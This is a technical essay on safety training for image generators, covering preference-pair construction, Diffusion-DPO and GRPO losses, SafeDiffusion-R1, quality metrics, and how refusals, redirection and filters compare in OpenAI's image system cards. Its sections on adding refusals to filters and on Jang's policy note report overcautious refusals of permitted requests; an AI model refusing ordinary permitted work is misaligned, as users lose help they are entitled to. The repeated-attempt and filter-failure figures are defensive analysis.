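Each offline example consists of a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected one. Paying people to compare images is expensive, so Liu, Chen and colleagues generated their pairs automatically for *AlignGuard* (2024, presented at ICCV 2025). They started from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm. A language model wrote a prompt about each concept, then rewrote it to remove the harmful element, changing as little else as possible. The generator to be trained produced images from both versions, which gave 23,690 pairs. They used 15,690 of these for training and the rest for testing.

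The two pictures in a pair have a similar layout, so training concentrates on what makes one of them unsafe. Liu and colleagues used every pair twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe one, and marked the safe picture as preferred both times. The first use teaches the model to produce a safe picture in place of an unsafe one, and the second protects its performance on ordinary prompts. When they left out the second use, the pictures got worse and the share of unsafe ones was 16% instead of 7%.

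Language models usually learn to refuse, and the nearest equivalent for an image generator is to produce a blank picture or a warning. Liu and colleagues tried both as the preferred picture, in place of a realistic alternative. Training with a black image left 21% of pictures unsafe and made picture quality worse, with an FID of 85.4 compared with 69.8 for the model with no safety training. Training with a warning sign over the unsafe picture left 16% unsafe, and training with the paired safe picture left 7%, both with almost no loss of quality.

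The weakness of automatically generated pairs is that nobody checks their labels. A picture is labeled unsafe if its prompt was unsafe, but detectors flagged only 51% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the unsafe test prompts before safety training. Detectors miss some violations, but many of these pairs probably still contain two harmless pictures. Training on those pairs teaches the model to avoid content the policy allows.

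A developer with a written decision rule can apply it to both pictures in each preference pair, keep only the pairs with different verdicts, and record which condition separates them. That condition determines what the model learns to produce instead. If the rejected picture is a nude of a named person, pairing it with a clothed picture of the same person teaches the model to add clothes, while pairing it with a nude of an invented person teaches it to change the face. The policy's exceptions need pairs in which the preferred picture shows the permitted content. For a prompt about breastfeeding, the preferred picture should show it accurately and the rejected one should hide it. AlignGuard's data has no such pairs because the safe picture is always the preferred one.

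### From a comparison to a training loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns these pairs into a loss. It began as a method for language models, and Diffusion-DPO adapts it to image generators. The derivation starts with a standard model of choice, in which each picture $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,c)$ for the prompt $c$. The probability that a judge prefers the safe picture $x^+$ to the unsafe picture $x^-$ is

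$$P(x^+\succ x^-)=\sigma\big(r(x^+,c)-r(x^-,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The developer wants a high average reward without moving far from the original model, $p_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ sets the price of moving away, the best possible model is

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

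$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. A developer can therefore train on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

A diffusion model can't readily calculate $p(x\mid c)$, because countless sequences of noise removal lead to the same picture. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains how Diffusion-DPO gets around this. It replaces the loss for a whole sequence with an upper bound that needs only one step at a time. At each step, the improvement in noise prediction stands in for the logarithm of the probability ratio, an approximation that *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) also sets out. If $E_\theta(x)$ is the current model's squared error on a noisy version of $x$, and $E_{\text{ref}}(x)$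 is the original model's, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(-B\big[(E_\theta(x^+)-E_{\text{ref}}(x^+))-(E_\theta(x^-)-E_{\text{ref}}(x^-))\big]\Big)$$

The scale factor $B$ combines $\beta$ with the number of steps and their weights.

Suppose the original model's error is 0.50 on both pictures and $B=5$. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. An update lowers the error on the safe picture to 0.40 and raises it on the unsafe one to 0.60. The bracket becomes $-0.10-0.10=-0.20$, so the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(1)$, or about 0.31. The pair's influence on the weights also falls, from 0.50 to 0.27 on the same scale, so training shifts toward pairs the model still gets wrong.

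The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the error rose to 0.60 on the safe picture and 0.80 on the unsafe one, the loss would also be 0.31, although the model had become worse at drawing both. When Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on general preferences in *Diffusion-SDPO*, both errors tended to rise while the gap between them widened.

Their remedy limits the weight $\lambda$ that an update gives to the rejected picture. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the directions in which the errors on the preferred and rejected pictures rise fastest. When these directions overlap, the limit is

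$$\lambda\le\frac{\lVert g^+\rVert^2}{g^+\cdot g^-}$$

Below this limit, a small update can't increase the error on the preferred picture. Fu and colleagues estimate the limit from the model's outputs, because calculating it over all the weights would take too much computation. Safety pairs are deliberately similar, so I expect their directions to overlap often and the limit to matter more than for ordinary preferences.

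Autoregressive generators can compute the probability of each image directly, so they don't need the noise approximation. Even so, *VCE* (2025) reports that training them for safety with ordinary DPO can be unstable.

### Training each category separately

AlignGuard trains a separate LoRA add-on for each of its seven categories. It then merges them by running 100 unsafe prompts and keeping, for each neuron, the add-on that most often has the strongest response. Across the categories, 4% to 9% of images were still unsafe with the merged add-on, compared with 16% to 22% with a single add-on trained on all seven categories.

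| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignGuard's test prompts | I2P prompts | Unsafe Diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 51% | 36% | 52% |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% |

People wrote the prompts in both I2P, the public collection of 4,703 prompts used in earlier sections, and Unsafe Diffusion. AlignGuard has the lowest rate on all three, but the comparison isn't equal. AlignGuard trained on the full set of prompts and pictures, while the erasure methods received only the seven category names because they collapsed when Liu and colleagues gave them all 723 concepts. The results show that preference training can handle hundreds of concepts, but not that it beats erasure on a short list.

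Merging the add-on into the weights stops a user from detaching it. But ordinary fine-tuning weakened several erasure methods, so a developer should repeat the dog-picture test here.

### Scoring new pictures during training

A fixed collection of pairs can't include mistakes that the model starts making during training. Online reward training, which FlowErase-RL also uses, addresses this by scoring pictures that the model has just drawn. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several pictures for each prompt and compares each one's reward $r_k$ with the others:

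$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_kA_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_k\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The ratio $\rho_k$ measures how much more likely the current model is than the copy that generated the image to take the same steps. Clipping it removes the incentive for large updates. The last term penalizes drift, measured by the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the original's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

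*Flow-GRPO* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty. On a task that tested composition, the model scored 0.95 either way, but one measure of picture quality was 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it. On a task that rewarded human preference, quality did not fall without the penalty, but the pictures lost their variety. Neither problem was visible from the reward alone. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) replaces clipping with a direct limit on divergence and reports less damage to quality and less forgetting.

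Dividing by $s$ causes a subtler problem, because it can make training optimize for meaningless differences in reward. Rewards of 0.299, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.301 give the same advantages as the widely spaced ones above. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), comparing images in pairs reduces this problem, while combining several rewards helps only to a limited extent.

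Developers already use this kind of training to improve image quality. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO and a drift penalty, and lists rewards for attractiveness and for matching the prompt. When a request is prohibited, the reward for matching the prompt favours the image that the policy bans.

### SafeDiffusion-R1

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, published in May, resolve that conflict by changing the text against which the program scores a picture. Their scorer, HPSv2, is based on CLIP, which represents pictures and text as lists of numbers that can be compared. They average the numbers for a few safe phrases, subtract the average for a few unsafe ones, and rescale the result to get a safety direction $v$. If a prompt's numbers $z$ point away from $v$, the program scores the picture against

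$$z'=\frac{z+0.5\,v}{\lVert z+0.5\,v\rVert}$$

In a two-dimensional example with $v=(1,0)$, suppose an unsafe prompt lies at $(-0.6,0.8)$. A picture that matches the prompt perfectly would normally score 1.00, and a neutral picture at $(0,1)$ would score 0.80. Against the shifted text, the matching picture scores 0.87 and the neutral one scores 0.99. The generator still receives the original prompt and learns to produce the safer picture for it.

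The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 harmless ones about the number, colour and position of objects. They tested it on I2P, using one detector for exposed body parts and another for inappropriate content in general.

| Method | Body parts detected | Inappropriate pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 48.9% |
| UCE | 182 | 31.3% |
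| ESD-u | 121 | 32.8% |
| Receler | 115 | 27.0% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main version | 31 | 18.1% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe phrases only | 15 | 33.4% |

The abstract gives 15 detections and 18.1% together, but they come from different versions. The version with the fewest detected body parts does much worse in the other categories. In the main version, 27 of the 31 detections were feet, bellies or armpits. Two erasure methods, SAeUron and AdvUnlearn, had slightly lower totals of 18 and 23.

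Kumar, Deria and colleagues also list an inappropriate-image rate of 19.8% for AlignGuard, which would make it a close second. But its rates in the five categories they report average 27.9%, and counting the two missing categories as zero gives an average close to the published figure.

The training also reduced unsafe images in categories that the unsafe training prompts didn't cover. Violence fell from 46.3% to 17.3% and self-harm from 47.9% to 15.9%, although harassment fell only from 37.5% to 25.1%. This is partly because the reward's safe phrases mention the absence of violence, gore and weapons as well as nudity. In separate work, AlignGuard's add-on for sexual content alone also reduced unsafe images in the violence category, from 54% to 25%. This wider effect is useful to a company that bans all these things, but one that bans nudity and allows battle scenes would have to check that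 the model could still generate them.

The model kept its general ability on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear with the right colours, numbers and positions. Its score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. Some of that gain may have come from harmless training prompts that resembled the test, but a version trained only on nudity prompts still reached 44.1%. FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3, which the team attributes to training on generated pictures. The penalty meant to limit the model's drift also appears to compare it with a recent copy of itself rather than with the original, which would limit sudden changes but not small ones that add up over time.

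When the reward only penalised resemblance to unsafe prompts, the unsafe score fell almost to zero because the model drew structureless images that matched no prompt. In a separate comparison, FID was 167.5 with that reward and 98.5 with the steering reward.

### What standard quality scores miss

Safety researchers usually use FID and CLIPScore to check whether safety training has damaged a model. FID compares two collections of pictures and ignores the prompts, while CLIPScore measures the overall similarity between a picture and its prompt. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a model can score well on both while getting objects, colours and numbers wrong.

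The evaluation used TIFA, a test with 25,829 questions about pictures generated from 4,081 prompts. For a prompt about an owl in a graduation cap, one question might be whether the owl is wearing a cap. A vision-language model answers each question from the picture, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The table also gives the average success rate of adversarial prompts and direct requests for nudity.

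| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | Unsafe requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 7.4% |
| SafeCLIP | 33.4 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 38.1% |
| SAGE | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2% |

DES retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards safe ones. It has a better FID than the original model but a lower question-answering score. That score fell by 13 points on food, while the CLIPScore for food stayed close to that for other categories. SafeCLIP did worst here. Friedrich and colleagues found little loss of quality with SafeCLIP, but they trained the image network with it from the start, which may have avoided much of the damage.

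Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the numbers that the text encoder produces for harmless prompts. They measure the spread of those numbers as

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ represents prompt $i$ and $\bar z$ is the average of all $n$ prompts. After DES training, the spread was 80% of the original, and for food it was 68%. They also compare each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after training, dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If three of five neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Categories with less spread or less overlap lost more on TIFA, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.90.

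The team's remedy, SAGE, is stronger evidence than those correlations, which cover only the categories of one method. SAGE adds two penalties to DES. One applies when the spread falls below the original's, and the other when the pattern of similarities between neighbouring prompts changes. The spread penalty alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, and the neighbour penalty alone raised it to 76.0. Preserving neighbours can also preserve a prompt's links to nudity, so SAGE shifts the numbers towards nudity before it compares them. In a smaller test, unsafe requests succeeded 1.1% of the time with that step and 4.3% without it.

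SAGE works only for methods that change the text encoder, so it can't repair AlignGuard or SafeDiffusion-R1, which train the image network. TIFA can still test them. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AlignGuard lowered the TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9, and 36.5% of unsafe requests succeeded. Liu and colleagues had reported success rates of 7% to 12% for adversarial prompts on version 1.5, using different starting prompts. With SAGE, 12.2% of unsafe requests succeeded on version 2.1, which is lower than AlignGuard's rate but ten times SAGE's rate on version 1.4. The FLUX.2 fine-tuning results in the section on auditing are more relevant to current models.

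### Signs that the training has failed

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted bodies | Wrong limbs or joints in permitted pictures of people | Test many poses, not only portraits |
| Bland substitutes | Nearly the same picture for different risky prompts | Draw several pictures per prompt and compare their variety with the original model's |
| Permitted images lost | Anatomy, breastfeeding or swimwear disappears or becomes vague | Score each exception in the policy separately |
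| Reward satisfied without safety | The reward rises but violations don't fall | Use a judge that played no part in training |

More training won't necessarily fix these failures. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes picture quality falling while the reward rises, and concludes that better clipping can't fully correct for a flawed reward model. Some permitted content may also disappear because the training changes the whole network. *SafeCtrl* (2025) makes this criticism of AlignGuard. It instead trains a separate module that finds the unsafe region of a picture and changes only that region. However, a separate module is easier to remove from downloaded weights, so the approach suits hosted models better.

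Training can also raise a model's reward without making it much safer. In one comparison, SafeDiffusion-R1 reports that training with a simpler reward on 100,000 harmless prompts and 1,900 unsafe ones made images match their prompts better than the original model's did. However, the average unsafe score on nudity prompts fell only from 0.99 to 0.82. With 7,000 harmless prompts, it fell to 0.25, so a large number of harmless prompts may dilute the safety training.

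### Stable Diffusion 3 and the human body

The best-known case of distorted bodies is Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open-weight model that Stability AI released in June 2024. The company called it its most sophisticated image model to date, but PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported that users soon found it produced monstrous figures. It had particular trouble with people lying on grass. According to The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3*, the model had outperformed the earlier SDXL in detail, variety and overall quality in the company's internal tests.

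Stability AI conceded in its *License Update* that the model "didn't meet our community's high expectations". When it released version 3.5 that October, it added that the earlier model hadn't fully met the company's own standards either, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

The cause is less certain. Many users blamed overly strict filtering of adult content, which Techzine reported as online speculation. The guess was plausible because Stability AI had said its filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed many pictures of people. But a similar symptom could have a different cause, and Friedrich and colleagues later found no measurable loss of quality from a filter that removed only 1.2% of the data. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the filter and comparing how well each version draws people in different poses.

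## Dividing the work between training, refusals and filters

Safety training can also target the language model that processes a request before the image network generates anything. In ChatGPT and Gemini, that model can decline the request or ask for a different picture. This is separate from filtering. In 2023, OpenAI listed ChatGPT's refusals and DALL·E 3's prompt classifiers as separate safeguards.

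Suppose a teacher asks for a photorealistic battlefield full of open wounds, and the policy bans photorealistic gore. A language model trained to refuse will reply that it can't make the picture. A model trained in safe completion will produce a permitted picture close to the request, perhaps the same field after the fighting. A filter is a separate program that only labels content as allowed or banned, so it can block the gory picture but can't suggest another.

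### Training a model to redirect a request

Older safety training taught language models to either answer a request in full or refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how this failed at OpenAI, whose o3 model fully answered one technical question but refused a more malicious-sounding question that asked for the same information. Safe-completion training focuses on the safety of the model's answer rather than the user's apparent intent.

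To create training examples, the developer attaches the written policy to each prompt and has a model reason about the policy before it answers. Another model discards the answers that break the policy. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone, so it has to apply the policy without seeing it. It learns to answer in full, to leave out restricted detail, or to refuse with an explanation and some alternatives.

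Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. Two scoring models rate each answer's helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r=h\,s$$

If a developer scored responses to the battlefield request this way, the gory picture might get $h=1$ and $s=0$, a bare refusal $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and a bloodless picture $h=0.7$ and $s=1$. Multiplying the scores would give rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so training would favour the bloodless picture. If the developer added the scores instead, the gory picture and the refusal would get nearly the same reward, 1.0 and 1.1.

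Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small reasoning model, one with refusal training and one with safe completion, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model's answers were safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and gave a third fewer of its answers the worst safety rating. But on malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model broke the policy slightly more often, though probably with less serious harm.

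All of these tests used text, and the results may not carry over to images, because a written answer can stay general and still be useful, whereas a picture has to show something specific. OpenAI nevertheless uses safe completions in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, and its October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still has a section on them.

### How refusals and blocks appear to a developer

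Google's image service reports the two kinds of safeguard differently. According to Google Cloud, a program that calls the service receives one of these responses when it gets no picture for safety reasons:

| What happened | What the service returns |
|---|---|
| The model declined | Usually a text explanation, with the finish reason STOP |
| A filter blocked the prompt | A blocked reason, in the feedback on the prompt |
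| A filter withheld the response | A finish reason such as IMAGE_SAFETY or IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT |

STOP is also the code for an ordinary finished answer, so a developer who counts only safety codes will miss every refusal by the model and underestimate how often users get no image.

When a filter blocks something, it can return a numerical code for the category. Sexual content, violence and hate each have separate codes for prompts and for finished images. Vulgar and toxic language have codes only for prompts, presumably because they concern wording. The code for a person or face applies only to finished images and depends on the customer's settings. Dangerous content has a code for prompts but none for images, so the filter would have to block a dangerous diagram produced from a harmless-sounding prompt under a broader code, such as "prohibited content".

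Some image requests fail for reasons unrelated to policy. In *Gemini Image Generation*, a thread on Google's developer forum, JC_Guy reported failures marked IMAGE_OTHER, with no explanation. The same prompt and image worked on a second attempt, which suggests a technical fault. Anyone measuring over-blocking should retry such requests before counting them as refusals.

### Adding refusals to filters

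OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, before it published its work on safe completion. To measure how much the chat model's refusals added to the filters, it ran the same tests with the filters alone and with both. The table converts OpenAI's scores into failure rates.

| Test prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with refusals |
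|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, refusals removed about a third of the remaining unsafe results but more than doubled over-refusal. Much of this came from violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where unsafe results fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. Both changes were much smaller for erotic content.

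This trade-off is common when a system has several safeguards and any of them can stop a request. If each of $n$ independent safeguards misses a share $m$ of violations and wrongly stops a share $b$ of permitted requests, the whole system has

$$\text{missed}=m^n,\qquad \text{wrongly stopped}=1-(1-b)^n$$

With $m=10\%$ and $b=3\%$, adding a second safeguard cuts missed violations from 10% to 1% but raises wrongful stops from 3% to 5.9%. A third cuts missed violations to 0.1% and raises wrongful stops to 8.7%. Each added safeguard prevents fewer additional violations than the one before, but wrongly stops almost as many additional permitted requests.

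Refusals made almost no difference in either direction in the row for real-world use, which is the most relevant to ordinary users. This suggests the chat model mostly declined requests that looked like tests. OpenAI doesn't explain why the unsafe rate was higher on the real-world prompts than on the deliberately difficult ones, but the sets covered different material.

### ChatGPT Images 2.0 with and without redirection

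In April 2026, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 3,112 prompts designed to produce violations. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then checked whether the prompt filter or the output filter would have caught the pictures that broke the policy. The image generator's ordinary instant mode, unlike its thinking mode, hasn't had safe-completion training. Thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more, which is why the totals for the two modes differ.

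| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the output filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed violations as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

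Thinking mode produced less than a third as many violations per picture, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completion training. The modes also differ in planning and web search, so this isn't a controlled comparison like the one Yuan and colleagues ran on text. Training is still the most likely main cause, given the size of the drop.

Yet the share of violations that would have reached users was almost the same. If $v$ is the share of pictures that violate the policy and $R$ is the filters' combined recall, that share is

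$$u=v\,(1-R)$$

In instant mode this is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.87%. In thinking mode $v$ was much lower, but the filters missed 12.5% of the violations, so the result was 0.84%. If the filters had also caught 96.1% of violations in thinking mode, only about 0.26% of pictures would have been missed violations.

At its measured rates, thinking mode would have produced 208 violations in 3,112 pictures, and the filters would have missed 26 of them. Training therefore prevented about 477 violations but reduced the number that got past the filters by only one. The most plausible explanation is that training and filters handle the same easy cases. When a prompt openly asks for something prohibited, the language model can easily redirect it and the prompt filter can easily block it. Once training has dealt with those requests, the remaining violations tend to come from prompts that look harmless.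 This would also explain why the prompt filter's recall fell much further than the output filter's. OpenAI hasn't published the results for individual prompts that could confirm this explanation.

The two filters' mistakes also overlap. In instant mode the output filter missed 12.7% of violations and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If those mistakes were independent, both filters would miss

$$0.127\times0.228\approx0.029$$

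or 2.9% of violations, about 20 pictures. They actually missed 27. The prompt filter caught 77% of all violations but only 69% of those that the output filter had missed, so it was weaker where the system needed it most. A difference of seven pictures could be partly chance, and in thinking mode the overlap was smaller still (12.5% missed, against 12.0% for independent filters). Even so, a developer shouldn't multiply two published miss rates and expect the product to describe the whole system.

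### Images 2.5 by category

OpenAI published results by category for Images 2.5 in September 2026. It has since released Images 2.6, but the 2.5 figures show how differently the safeguards work from one rule to another. The table gives OpenAI's reported outcomes for the Sunburst version of the model. The last column, calculated from these outcomes, shows how many of the requests that didn't produce a safe picture produced an unsafe one.

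| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Shown, as a share of blocked and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
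| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

Sexual and hate prompts led to unsafe pictures being shown at similarly low rates, but for different reasons. OpenAI blocked nearly nine in ten sexual prompts, whereas nearly nine in ten hate prompts produced a picture the grader judged safe. Sexual requests tend to use recognisable words and produce recognisable pictures, so a filter can detect them reliably. Whether a picture is hateful depends more on its purpose, and a model can often draw the subject without the hostile message.

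OpenAI's "Unsafe Generation Blocked" category covers any prompt that the moderation system blocked so that no image appeared, including requests stopped before the generator ran. Some of those requests would have produced harmless pictures, so the 89.1% for sexual content isn't evidence that the model can draw pornography or that data filtering failed. The safe pictures are also ambiguous, because they may result from successful redirection or from test prompts that were too weak to produce a violation.

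The wrongdoing category, which covers violent and non-violent crime, had the highest rate of unsafe pictures shown. The filters blocked only about four in five of the requests that didn't produce a safe picture. The share of harmful requests they blocked may be lower, since some blocked requests may have been harmless. An ordinary-looking diagram can have harmful instructions in its labels, so a filter has to understand those instructions as well as recognise the objects.

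OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may contain errors and that some categories had few prompts. The extremism percentages, for example, are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the apparent improvement from 2.56% for Images 2.0 to zero would be a difference of one picture.

The April and September figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. The rate of missed violations for Images 2.0 was 0.87% of pictures in instant mode in April, but 1.64% when OpenAI ran it as the baseline in September. The newer Images 2.5 had a lower rate on the September test, 1.09%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

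Neither card reports over-blocking, which OpenAI had measured in 2025. Every prompt in these tests was meant to produce a violation, so a service that blocked all requests would have scored perfectly.

### How trained rules and filters compare

A trained rule can be in the language model or the image network, and the two behave differently enough to need separate columns.

| | Trained language model | Trained image network | Separate filter |
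|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Needs more training | Needs more training, or retraining after new data filtering | New policy text, list or threshold |
| Use of context | Conversation and uploads | Only what reaches the network | Anything the operator connects, including account records |
| Copied weights | Holds if the user keeps this model in the system | Holds until further training | Optional for the user |
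| Over-blocking | Can offer an alternative | Can damage permitted pictures without any notice | Withholds the picture, but the threshold is adjustable |
| Cost | Training, plus any reasoning time | Training | A check on each request or picture |
| Ease of inspection | Gives some reasons in text | Visible only through tests of its pictures | Can log a score or category for each decision |

The clearest advantage of filters is that they can be changed quickly. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI found that a few of the model's biology images were accurate enough that they might help a novice with harmful tasks. It wrote a version of its biological policy for images and had the safety monitor apply it to all the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI also lets public figures opt out of being depicted, and a filter can check an updated list of names the same day, whereas removing each new name from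 the model's weights would take far longer.

Developers can also improve filters without changing the generator. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier. In the company's evaluation on uploaded pictures, it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Reviewers would therefore have about half as many images to check, and each flag would be roughly 1.9 times ($1/0.52$) as likely to be correct.

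The gap in context between filters and trained rules has narrowed. Early filters often looked for particular words or objects, but OpenAI's safety monitor is a reasoning model that takes the policy, the prompt and the picture as input. Changing how it reasons may also require training, but that training doesn't change the generator. A filter still differs from a trained rule in that it runs outside the generator, where the operator can give it information such as a consent record or an account's history.

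A language model is better than an output filter at handling requests that need interpretation. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, explained why the company was moving away from blanket refusals. Without clear guidelines, its model had refused requests to make a person heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that those features were offensive. She also argued that a complete ban on hate symbols would block educational uses. Unlike an output filter that sees only the picture, a language model that sees the whole conversation can ask what a swastika is for.

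The comparison reverses when a user has a copy of the weights. Filters become less effective, and so does redirection by a separate language model, because the user can replace that model. When one model both reads the request and draws the picture, the redirection at least comes with the weights.

Both filters and training over-block, but a filter's errors are easier to count. For GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI built a classifier to detect children in uploaded photographs, because ChatGPT didn't then allow edits to realistic pictures of children. It caught 97% of the children in a test set and correctly labelled 77.6% of the adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

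That test set contained more children than adults, which is unlikely on most services. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 uploaded portraits show a child and the classifier labels all the misjudged adults as children. It would flag 97 children and about 202 adults, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The caution may still be justified for this category, but the same error rates would be hard to defend for mild violence.

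The more images a filter checks, the more it wrongly blocks. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, a filter that wrongly withheld 0.1% would block 4 million. Training costs about the same however many people use the model, but its side effects extend to every image, and developers can't undo them by lowering a threshold.

Filters are also easier to inspect than trained behaviour. OpenAI (2026) gave the CSAM classifier its own model card, which covers performance across demographic groups, tests by outside partners and known limitations. According to Newsroom America, one of those partners, the image service fal, found that reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Nobody can isolate a rule in an image model's weights and test it this way, so a developer can only generate images and look at the results.

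### Should a hosted service rely mainly on filters?

Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) assumes that an image model can produce harmful content whatever the developer does to the data. Microsoft filters its training data and then relies on prompt and output filters in its products. The card describes no training to make the model refuse or redirect requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists more layers, adding supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to dataset filtering and product filters.

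The ChatGPT Images 2.0 results support Microsoft's choice in one respect. With both filters running, a model that produced violations in 22.0% of pictures was about as safe for users as one that produced them in 6.7%. Yousaf and colleagues found that safety training can make a generator worse at following permitted prompts, and filters avoid that risk. A company can also keep its filters when it replaces the generator, but it has to repeat the safety training.

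But those results assume that both filters work. OpenAI's counts also show what would happen if one of them failed:

| Filters running | Unsafe pictures shown, instant mode | Unsafe pictures shown, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% |
| Output filter only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Prompt filter only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% | 6.7% |

Training makes little difference until another safeguard fails, and then it makes a large one. Filters can fail because of an outage, a badly chosen threshold or a new feature that bypasses them. If someone steals the weights, the last row applies, at least until the thief trains the model further.

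Repeated attempts are another problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $u$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-u)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.87% chance of success, forty attempts would succeed at least once about 29% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a determined user will learn from failures, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Neither training nor filters solved this in the April test, since both modes had nearly the same $u$. Account enforcement instead reduces $n$, the number of attempts. OpenAI has started pausing ChatGPT access for 24 hours when someone tries to find child abuse material, and repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

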